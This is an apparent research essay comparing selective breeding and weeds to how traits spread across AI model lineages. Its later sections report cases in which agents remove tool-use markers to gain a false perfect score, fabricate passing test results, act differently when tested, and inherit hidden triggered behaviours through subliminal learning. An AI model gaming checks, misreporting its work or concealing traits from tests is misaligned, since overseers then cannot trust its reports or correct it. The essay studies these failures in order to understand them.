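Dairy breeding resembles the situation of a few frontier AI lineages more closely than fox or hen breeding does. Farmers use frozen semen, so one outstanding bull can father calves in thousands of herds. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein born in 1962, had 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and more than 2 million great-granddaughters. According to UC Davis, his chromosomes account for almost 14 percent of the genome of American Holsteins.

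Chief also carried a mutation in a gene called *APAF1*, which embryos need to develop their nervous system. Calves with one copy of the mutation are healthy, but those with two die in the womb, usually between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy. Nobody bred for the mutation, which did not improve milk yield but spread along with Chief's valuable milk genes.

The mutation stayed hidden for almost fifty years because it ends a pregnancy only when both parents are carriers and both pass it on, which is rare. When 4.5 percent of cattle are carriers, the chance is (0.045 / 2)², or about one pregnancy in 2,000. A farmer with a hundred cows would expect one such loss in twenty years, among many losses with other causes. Even in the 1980s and 1990s, when more than 8 percent of American Holsteins were carriers, the chance was only about one in 600.

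Geneticists at the US Department of Agriculture found the problem in 2011 by searching the DNA records of tens of thousands of Holsteins for stretches of chromosome that animals inherited from one parent but never from both. Given the actual matings in one set of 58,453 cattle, about 23 animals would have been expected to have two copies of a certain stretch of chromosome 5, but none did. If two copies were harmless, the chance of finding none would be about one in ten billion. The geneticists traced the stretch back to Chief. The group that later moved to UC Davis had already sequenced the DNA of Chief and one of his sons, and according to UC Davis, it identified a likely mutation in less than 24 hours. Commercial tests of more than 246,000 Holsteins have since found no animal with two copies.

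The researchers estimated the damage at about 525,000 lost pregnancies worldwide over 35 years, or $420 million at $800 each. They valued the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion, about seventy times as much. The milk figure is generous because it compares Chief with an average bull of 1962, when a breeder without Chief would have used another very good one, and because it leaves out the cost of the extra feed. Even so, a fully informed breeder would almost certainly have used Chief and tested his descendants.

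*Bovine Exome Sequence Analysis and Targeted SNP Genotyping of Recessive Fertility Defects* notes that breed associations and semen companies have reported carriers of recessive fertility defects since August 2011. Farmers can therefore avoid mating two carriers while keeping the rest of Chief's inheritance. By 2015 the share of carriers had fallen to 2 percent. This approach works because about half of a carrier's calves inherit his good milk genes without the mutation. In Nordic Red cattle, however, one missing piece of DNA both kills embryos and raises milk yield, so selection for milk keeps it common.

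A developer who finds a hidden fault in a successful model needs to know whether the fault and the model's skill depend on the same features of the weights. If they do, each round of selection for the skill will tend to bring the fault back. If the fault merely arose in the same training run as the skill, further training may remove it easily.

There are other cases like Chief's. *Four novel candidate causal variants for deficient homozygous haplotypes in Holstein cattle* lists seven numbered Holstein defects for which researchers have a probable cause, and links them to the breed's small number of founders. It also finds that national herds carry different sets of defects because breeders in each country chose different bulls. Keeping several lineages therefore makes it less likely that all of them share the same hidden fault, although it does not prevent such faults.

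That matters for AI because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work. A blind spot does little harm if the checking model does not share it, much as one copy of the *APAF1* mutation does no harm. If one lineage in five has the blind spot and companies pair models at random, both models will have it in one pairing in 25. If all five lineages were distilled from the same ancestor, both models may have it in every pairing. As with the cattle, a single customer would see too few of the resulting failures to recognise a pattern, so somebody would have to pool the records.

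### Weeds that farmers cannot tell from rice

The cattle breeders could not see the harmful gene, but this protected it from selection for only a few decades. In a farmer's field, selection favours weeds that are hard to recognise. Barnyard grass is among the worst weeds of rice paddies, and in some paddies its seedlings grow upright like young rice. Botanists attribute the likeness to generations of hand weeding, in which farmers pulled up the plants they could recognise and the others set seed.

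The process can be fast. Suppose one barnyard grass seedling in a hundred looks like rice, and a weeder misses 60 percent of the lookalikes but only 20 percent of the others. If the survivors produce equal amounts of seed and offspring resemble their parents, the odds of being a lookalike triple every year, and after five years lookalikes make up 71 percent of the weeds. A more careful weeder, who still misses 60 percent of the lookalikes but only 2 percent of the others, leaves far fewer weeds in the first year. But lookalikes then make up 90 percent of the weeds after two years, and her extra care removes few additional weeds after that.

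Other methods of weed control favour other traits. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, a study of 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 rice-growing countries, found several mutations that protect the weeds from herbicides by altering the molecules the herbicides attack. Resembling rice doesn't protect a weed from herbicide, so a farmer who switches to herbicide removes the advantage of the resemblance, at least until resistance spreads. Developers could similarly screen candidate AI systems with tests that depend on different kinds of evidence.

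Weedy rice also resembles the crop, but largely because it descends from cultivated rice that went feral. *Genomic revolution of US weedy rice* reports that this has happened several times independently around the world. The weed competes aggressively with the crop, and a single plant per square metre can cut the yield by more than 200 kilograms per hectare. Because it is so closely related to the crop, it is hard to kill with herbicides that spare the crop. Feral dogs support the expectation that feral AI systems would keep the good habits of their domesticated ancestors, but weedy rice counts against it, because it became a pest despite its domesticated ancestry.

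The comparison with weeds, like the earlier one with pesticides, applies only to things that reproduce despite efforts to control them. Farmers choose the rice seed they sow, while weeds such as barnyard grass sow themselves. Models that only their developer copies are like rice in this respect, and models that outsiders copy and modify are more like barnyard grass.

### How models differ from livestock

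Breeders can only choose among the animals that are born. The fox team could reject an aggressive pup, but it could not change what the pup would pass on. If the team had trained the pup to behave, the pup's offspring would have needed the same training. Developers can retrain a model directly, and a successor built from those weights starts with the result. One round of retraining can therefore achieve more than many rounds of selection, but it does not help with faults that go unnoticed, as the *APAF1* mutation did for decades.

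The fox breeders also had more candidates to choose from. Trut counts 45,000 foxes over forty years, and the team could select the tamest few percent, while a developer may have a handful of finished models. But a fox generation takes about a year, while OpenAI has recently replaced its leading model every two months.

Testing is easier for animal breeders than for AI developers. A month-old fox does not know that its behaviour in front of the experimenter decides whether it will breed, so the test is a fair sample of how it treats people. A language model may recognise that it is being tested. The fact that simple behavioural tests have worked for animal breeders is therefore weaker support for relying on them with AI than it appears.

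The largest difference is that animals come to the breeder with drives that evolved in the wild. Breeding weakens these drives more often than it removes them. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur animals, reviews the evidence. Domestic pigs and chickens are less vigilant than their wild relatives and more tolerant of strangers, but sows still want to build nests and hens still want to perch and bathe in dust. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, for less fear of humans, the birds became calmer and explored less, but their motivation to perch and dust-bathe did not change.

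Models have no wild ancestors, so developers have no inherited fear or hunger to breed out. This favours Boudry's view that a drive to survive would have to come from somewhere else. But human writing, which Boudry names as the source of models' deceptive text, is also full of people who bargain for their lives, so training on it can give a model the outward pattern of a survival drive before any selection. If such patterns are as hard to remove as a hen's urge to dust-bathe, choosing milder candidates will make them rarer without eliminating them. If they are more like habits, retraining may erase them. Animal breeding cannot show which is right, because animals do not get their behaviour from text.

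## Experiments with digital organisms and self-modifying programs

Experiments with evolving computer programs come closest to testing what a breeder with complete control over copying can achieve. Researchers can run many generations in a day, read every instruction that a program passes on, and delete any copy they like. Animal breeders, by contrast, wait months or years for each generation and can't see most of what their animals inherit.

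### Tierra, where nobody chose

In Tierra, programs evolved without a breeder. The biologist Thomas Ray built the system around 1990 and started it with an "ancestor" program that only copied its own instructions into a free area of the computer's memory. As *Models of Extinction* explains, the copies then competed for memory and processing time. Random changes to the copies supplied variation. Ray set no goal and did not choose which programs were copied, so a program could become common only by copying itself faster or lasting longer than others.

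Runs of Tierra produce kinds of programs that nobody wrote. According to *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009), some are parasites that use another program's code, and others are "hyper-parasites" that set traps for the parasites and take their processing time. A parasite that uses another program's copying code doesn't need its own, so it can be shorter and take less time to copy.

The person who writes the rules for sharing resources has a lot of influence over which programs spread. Standish's *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* reports that Ray at first gave every program in Tierra the same processing time, which favoured the shortest ones. If a program of length ℓ takes time proportional to ℓ to copy itself, and receives processing time in proportion to ℓᵏ, its copying rate is proportional to ℓᵏ⁻¹. With equal shares, *k* is 0, and a program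 half as long copies itself twice as fast. A later version of Tierra let the operator change *k*, and a setting that favoured long programs made them grow until a single one took up more than half of the memory.

Standish studied one run in detail and found no sign that complexity had increased, even though the programs had become longer. This somewhat supports Boudry's view that blind selection would need a very long time to build a complex drive from nothing. Parasitism is easier to evolve, because a program can become a parasite partly by losing code.

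### The organisms that stopped copying during the test

Tierra inspired a similar system called Avida, which researchers at the California Institute of Technology created in 1993. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes Avida's organisms as small programs that copy themselves on a grid. Each gets slices of processing time, and some earn bonus time, for example by performing simple tasks with numbers the system supplies. An organism with more processing time copies itself faster.

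*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, used the system to study whether organisms became more robust to harmful mutations when mutation rates were high. Faster copying would have made the results harder to interpret, so Ofria tried to remove every mutation that caused it. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment, and measured its copying rate. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and returned the others to the population.

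Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test recorded them as harmless. Back in the population, where the inputs differed, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of not performing it during a test. If it passes the test, it benefits from performing the task in the main population.

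A single random test is a weak defence against this. Suppose the organisms that get through copy themselves 10 percent faster on average. The test halves their starting number, but over the next 50 generations without another test, their numbers relative to the others grow by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If every organism took the test in every generation, their relative numbers would shrink, because each generation would multiply them by 1.1 × 0.5, or 0.55. With these figures, they become more common if tests are more than about seven generations apart.

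Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population, rather than in a separate test, and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This also caught gradual speedups that comparing mutants only with their parents can miss. If each mutant is 1 percent faster than its parent and the test is too coarse to detect that, the line doubles its speed in about 70 steps. A developer who compares each model only with the previous release could miss a slow change in the same way.

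The organisms were what Lo and Zhao call a display type, and they had almost no display cost because they stopped copying only during a brief test. Lo and Zhao's model predicts that no penalty, even the deletion Ofria used, can favour genuine compliance in that case.

The experiment also weakens Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, which holds that only an already selfish system has a reason to hide its selfishness. Selection can produce concealment in programs far too simple to have reasons or want anything. Mutations produced some of Ofria's organisms that happened to stop copying during the test, and the system deleted faster copiers that did not stop.

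Ofria's experiment is a poor forecast for AI models because he could delete any organism but did not choose which survivors reproduced. The organisms copied themselves, so faster copying was always an advantage outside the test. AI checkpoints don't copy themselves, so hiding a trait during tests would not by itself make it common. A habit of cutting corners might still spread if it raised scores on programming tests and disappeared during safety tests.

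The other problem is that Lehman and colleagues don't say how many generations the evasion took to appear, so the experiment can't show whether ten would be enough. Random mutation had to build the organisms' response to the test inputs, which presumably took many generations. A language model that can already tell a test from ordinary use would not need that step.

### Programs that satisfied the letter of the test

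Ofria's case combines culling by a breeder with free copying by the organisms. Other cases in the same collection involve ordinary breeding, in which a score determines how many offspring each program has. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, favours programs that pass more of the tests a person has written. Researchers once gave it a faulty sorting program and checked whether the output was sorted. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted.

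In another GenProg experiment, programs scored well if their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. The researchers controlled all the copying but had left the answers where the programs could change them.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. They do say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. In the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. A breeder who can inspect the results and run the experiment again has a good chance of fixing a faulty test, if the failure does no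 lasting damage.

### Selection among parallel learners

The programs in these cases changed through mutation, whereas AI models change mainly through training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the effect of adding selection to training. It used population-based training, in which several learners train side by side and, at regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. The method also randomly changes some of the learners' training settings.

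The researchers began with a small game in which a learner chooses between cooperating and defecting at every step. A learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains a full point at the next step. The researchers wanted learners that ignored future rewards, so they trained each one only on its immediate reward, which should make it always defect.

Learners trained without selection almost always defected. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Learners that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from it by the time the researchers compared scores, so they were more likely to be copied. Each learner's own training still pushed it towards defecting, but selection pushed more strongly towards cooperating.

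The researchers then tested a simulated news service, in which learners influence the future by changing users. There were ten types of user and ten types of article, and each learner tried to predict what a user would click. Showing users a type of article always increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the recommendations visited less often. A learner could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The researchers ran 20 learners with and without selection, and repeated the comparison 20 times. In the runs with selection, they copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

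With selection, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The mix of users typically narrowed to one type within a few hundred steps, or a few tens of rounds of copying. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the simulated users changed in response to any recommendations. Selection increased the change only among learners with an accuracy above about 60 percent, and reduced it among less accurate ones.

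This is good evidence that adding selection can alter behaviour even when the score stays the same, but weaker evidence that the effect depends on copying. When the researchers replaced copying with another learning method that rewarded results over several steps, learners in the game again began to cooperate. A different kind of learner, trained with no selection, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Any process that rewards longer-term results can have this effect, and selection among learners is one such process.

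Moving learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive, reduced cooperation to near its level without selection in most cases. With ten learners and replacement at every step, however, cooperation still reached 20 percent. In the news service, the remedy made no significant difference. So a company that gives several versions of an assistant to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the happiest users may be selecting the version that changed its users most, and rotating the groups may not prevent that.

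### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The experiments described so far changed small programs or small networks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied selection to agents built on a commercial language model. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

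It starts with one software-writing agent, made up of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. Only the code evolves while the model's weights stay fixed, so each generation consists of new agents that use the same model.

Each iteration has four steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
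2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise the system discards it.

A run produces 80 new agents over 80 iterations. The agents form a branching tree, so any one line of descent has fewer than 80 generations. On SWE-bench, a test based on faults in real Python software, the original agent solved 20 percent of the tasks and the best agent solved 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

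The archive contributed to these gains. A version that always modified its latest working agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. In the successful SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage twice included a child that scored below its parent. Keeping only the top scorer would have ended that lineage. This fits the earlier point that selection slows when the spread among candidates shrinks.

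The gains also came much faster than selection among random changes could have produced, because a language model wrote each change with a purpose. Selection only determined which changes later versions built on.

### An agent with a perfect score

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment of 150 iterations to fix a fault in the agents. The language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything when its input was very long. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

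To measure how often the model imitated tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents that did this less scored higher, up to a maximum of 2.

Agent 96 reduced the problem and scored 1.67, while Agent 114 scored 2 without solving it. Agent 114's code no longer added the markers, although the instructions had said not to change them, so the scoring program had nothing to find. The agent may not have intended to cheat, since its code described the edit as a switch to a more structured format. Its intent would not affect selection, because the rule for picking parents uses only the score.

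This took two modifications, and it is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a few generations can be enough to defeat a test when a capable model writes the changes. It happened although the researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents. They found that this kind of failure was more frequent when the program was not hidden.

The damage such an agent does depends on how strongly the system favors high scores when it picks parents. If the chance of being picked is proportional to the score, agent 114 is about 20 percent more likely to be picked than agent 96 would be with the same number of offspring. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, that picks the best-scoring agent to make the next changes. Under that rule, the agent with the false perfect score would become the parent of the next version.

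### Successors in 2026

Later systems have changed how parents are chosen and what agents can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the performance of all its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), much as dairy farmers judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed procedure for deciding what an agent should change about itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. On a set of 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14 to 34 percent, about as much as in the original system. The method also worked outside programming, where agents that predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers improved from 0 to 71 percent. The zero exaggerates the improvement because the original agent failed to give its answers in the required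 format.

Improvements to the procedure carried over to a new subject. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics were better than the original agent at producing agents that grade mathematics. The researchers say this does not show that improvement will speed up by itself or continue without limit. In their main experiments, people still set the language model, the tests and the rule for picking parents.

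### Breeding or a step towards an ecosystem

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as breeding. He likens it to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria in a dish with antibiotics, a comparison he credits to Claude. The experiments' designs help decide between these views.

| Experiment | What makes new variants | What decides which are copied |
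|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Random changes | The programs' own success at copying |
| Ofria's Avida experiment | Random mutation | The same, after a test removes some mutants |
| Population-based training | Training and random changes to settings | A score that people chose |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model editing code | A fixed rule based on a test score and number of offspring |
| Hyperagents | A language model editing code and its own procedure for making changes | A similar fixed rule in the main experiments |

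Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine as it stands. No agent in it can copy itself without the fixed rule, and the researchers chose both the rule and the tests. The researchers are breeders even though they don't approve each change, just as a farmer would be if he programmed a machine to sort seeds by size.

His account leaves out that agents can affect the evidence the test uses. Agent 114 raised its score without doing the task, and so did the GenProg program that deleted the answers. People wrote the criterion in both cases, so these are failures of breeding and not yet an ecosystem. They fit the point Müller and colleagues made in their reply to Boudry, that breeding under human control can still go wrong.

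Müller and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger if agents could rewrite the rule for picking parents. A change that made the rule favour an agent's own descendants would then spread even if it did not improve the agent's programming. Zhang and colleagues suggested future work that would let agents edit this part of the system, and *Hyperagents* includes preliminary results on improving the rule automatically.

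Rana and Singh's proposed checklist gives a more detailed answer than either label. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces new versions of itself, passes its code on to them, and has a powerful source of variation. It stays contained because benchmarks supply the reward and the agents run in isolated environments with time limits and little network access. An operator could loosen both constraints without any new discovery.

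Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherit ordinary code, so anyone can compare agent 114 with its parent line by line and see that the markers are gone. Developers of language models lack this advantage when a successor inherits weights, because comparing the two files shows only billions of changed numbers.

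## Experiments on traits that language models pass to their successors

A trait can hitchhike only if new models inherit it from earlier ones. Researchers can't tell whether this will happen by reading a language model's weights, so they have planted traits in models, trained new models from them, and tested whether the new models have the same traits.

### A preference learned from lists of numbers

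In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, meaning a standing instruction, that tells it to love a certain animal.
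2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers take a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about the animal, and train it on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. They ask this student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

Some student models favour the same animal as their teacher model in their answers, even though the training data never mentions an animal. With Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B and its usual system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent.

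The effect is inconsistent. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins, and none in Meta's Llama 3.1. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested a small OpenAI model with paraphrased sentences instead of numbers. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly, and one had no significant effect.

Asking a student for its favourite can also miss part of what it inherited. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared teachers that loved the colour crimson with teachers that hated it. Students of the teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of the teachers that hated it. But in both groups, the students' representations of unrelated images shifted towards crimson by a similar amount.

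### Why a shared base model matters

Transfer is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model, meaning they had the same weights before the experiment. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If a student starts from the teacher's original weights and takes one sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher, whatever the data, the step cannot move it away from the teacher's trait.

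The reason is easiest to see if the teacher got its trait from one small change to its weights, *d*, in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on the trait. Let *J* be a table of how much each output on the number lists changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on the lists then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. A student that tries to shrink the squared difference changes its own weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. Its error on the trait therefore changes in proportion to

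−*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = −|*Jd*|²

A square is never negative, so the error falls or stays the same, whatever the lists contain. A student with a different base model has a different *J*, so the product is no longer a square and the error can rise or fall.

The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small network that identifies handwritten digits. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to identify digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then correctly identified an average of 55.3 percent of real digits, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

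On 78 percent of training steps, the student's changes pointed slightly towards better digit reading. When the researchers removed that part of each change, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. This remedy requires a way to measure the trait, so developers can't use it against a trait they don't know about.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's activations, the values it computes while reading. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the teacher's number lists shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent the same idea along different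 directions, so one model's number lists do little to teach a different model to love cats.

The rule has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. Still, this kind of inheritance is much more likely when a developer builds several releases on one base model than when it trains each release from random weights, or when a rival distils the model into a different base.

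### Whether it happens in ordinary development

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on traits. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also weakened when the researchers removed the system prompt, with the share of the students' answers that mentioned wolves falling from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

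Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA). If companies change all the weights when they build a successor, the effect may matter much less to them than the experiments suggest. But LoRA isn't the only way to produce it, because Kitkana and Arora saw it when they trained all the weights of a tiny network. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

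A love of owls is also a very simple trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three traits closer to those a developer might worry about.

| Trait | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated requests | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French after a female name | Lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name |
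| Cheating at chess by tampering with the game | Lists of numbers | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

Students that learned from ordinary teachers' number lists did not cheat more often than the original model, so training on numbers alone did not cause the increase in cheating. A student with a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron, learned almost nothing about counting letters from the Qwen teacher's text.

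The French habit is the most worrying result, because the student inherited a behaviour and the condition that triggers it. A developer's tests can easily miss a trait that appears only under an unusual condition. However, the students in the chess and main French experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain much more information than the text itself. Passing on the French habit through text alone took 50 times as much data. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, but most outsiders don't. Dubiński and colleagues treat their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

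### Ten generations of owls

Most of these studies stop after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three teachers to prefer owls, and each later model was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on number lists from the model before it. All the teachers' answers to questions about animals mentioned owls. The share fell to 55.6 percent in the first students and 21.1 percent in the tenth generation, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model.

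After the first step, each generation kept about 90 percent of the previous one's rate on average, so the habit would halve roughly every six generations. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring the heritability that the breeder's equation requires. However, the result covers only one harmless trait in one small model, and the researchers picked two of the three teachers because nearly all their replies passed the filter.

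When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, so a developer that tested only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. But the models' activations had still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. When the researchers added one of these models' shifts to the original model's activations, the original model mentioned owls in an average of 18.9 percent of answers across the three lineages, also without the prompt.

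Traits also tend to fade or hold steady when the training text openly expresses them. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the model on its predecessor's writing. A trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs that used documents as training text. The growth was also sensitive to small changes in training. In one chat experiment, optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished when it learned from 26. Models whose traits grew tended to become incoherent, and one eventually answered almost entirely in emojis.

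The results changed when Roe and colleagues kept training the same weights from round to round and taught the model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. Traits then grew reliably, often with only a small loss of coherence. When each round started again from the original weights, traits mostly didn't grow. The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer model's answers, which is exaggerated but not absurd for a company that trains on its customers' ratings. Inheritance alone seems to preserve a trait at best, and the trait grows only if something favours it.

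### Traits that change together

Hitchhiking also requires a link between the inherited trait and one that the developer wants. The best-known evidence for such links is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained on the narrow task of writing computer code with security flaws began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nief and colleagues, later work found the same effect in several model families and sizes. Narrow training can also have broad effects other than bad behaviour. For example, models trained on centuries-old bird names sometimes adopt the persona of someone from that period.

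Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to train a model on a narrow task without making it behave worse elsewhere. They varied the learning schedule but found no convincing case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better overall. The training shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the training task and on unrelated questions, which suggests that the same internal change affects both. The damage varied between questions, and the model's activations on a question before training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards.

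*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how teaching a model each of 30 traits affected the others, and found consistent clusters of related traits that changed together. Traits in a model are therefore correlated, much as Darwin observed in animals.

These experiments don't measure the genetic correlation, *r*, in the formula for correlated response, because the researchers deliberately changed one trait and observed the others. Measuring *r* would require comparing candidates that a breeder could choose between. The two methods should give similar results if a developer's candidates differ mainly in how much flawed code they learned from, but the correlation could be much weaker if the candidates differ mostly by chance.

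### Goblins at OpenAI

Researchers planted or provoked all the traits described so far. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that arose by accident in released models. The word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. In training, the program that scored answers for nerdiness had tended to give higher scores to those that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

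As creature words became more common in the Nerdy personality's answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This looks like hitchhiking through training, since OpenAI wanted playfulness and also got mentions of goblins. The case is weaker evidence of inheritance than the experiments because no comparison model was trained without the recycled answers. GPT-5.5 had also begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty scoring may have affected it directly.

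There is also no sign that goblins influenced which models OpenAI released or built on. The experiments don't provide evidence of this kind of influence either, because the researchers chose which model would teach the next one, and no experiment measured whether a trait changes how often a model is copied.

### Whether further training removes a trait

OpenAI responded by retiring the Nerdy personality, correcting the scoring and removing training examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to its coding product. Filtering out words works well when the trait is the use of those words, but subliminal learning suggests that a filter can miss a less obvious trait when the successor has the same base model. An instruction only hides the trait.

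*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the broadest recent test of removing unwanted traits. The researchers, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour, and built on whatever scored best. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

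For each fault, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Anthropic says that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because only they could revise their ideas after seeing results.

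Scores for following instructions also fell after the removal of any of the ten faults, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, although each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one fault can make another worse, so the links that help traits hitchhike can also make them harder to remove.

A smaller trial was closer to commercial practice. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the checkpoint's score for good behaviour to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The most successful dataset had only about 2,400 examples. Because the agent was trying to raise this score, the 65 percent figure probably overstates the result somewhat.

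These results strongly support the earlier point that retraining can outdo many rounds of selection if developers can measure the fault. Anthropic's assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents shows why this condition matters. Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, and it suspects better training was responsible. But its tests before release had not revealed how serious the misbehaviour was.

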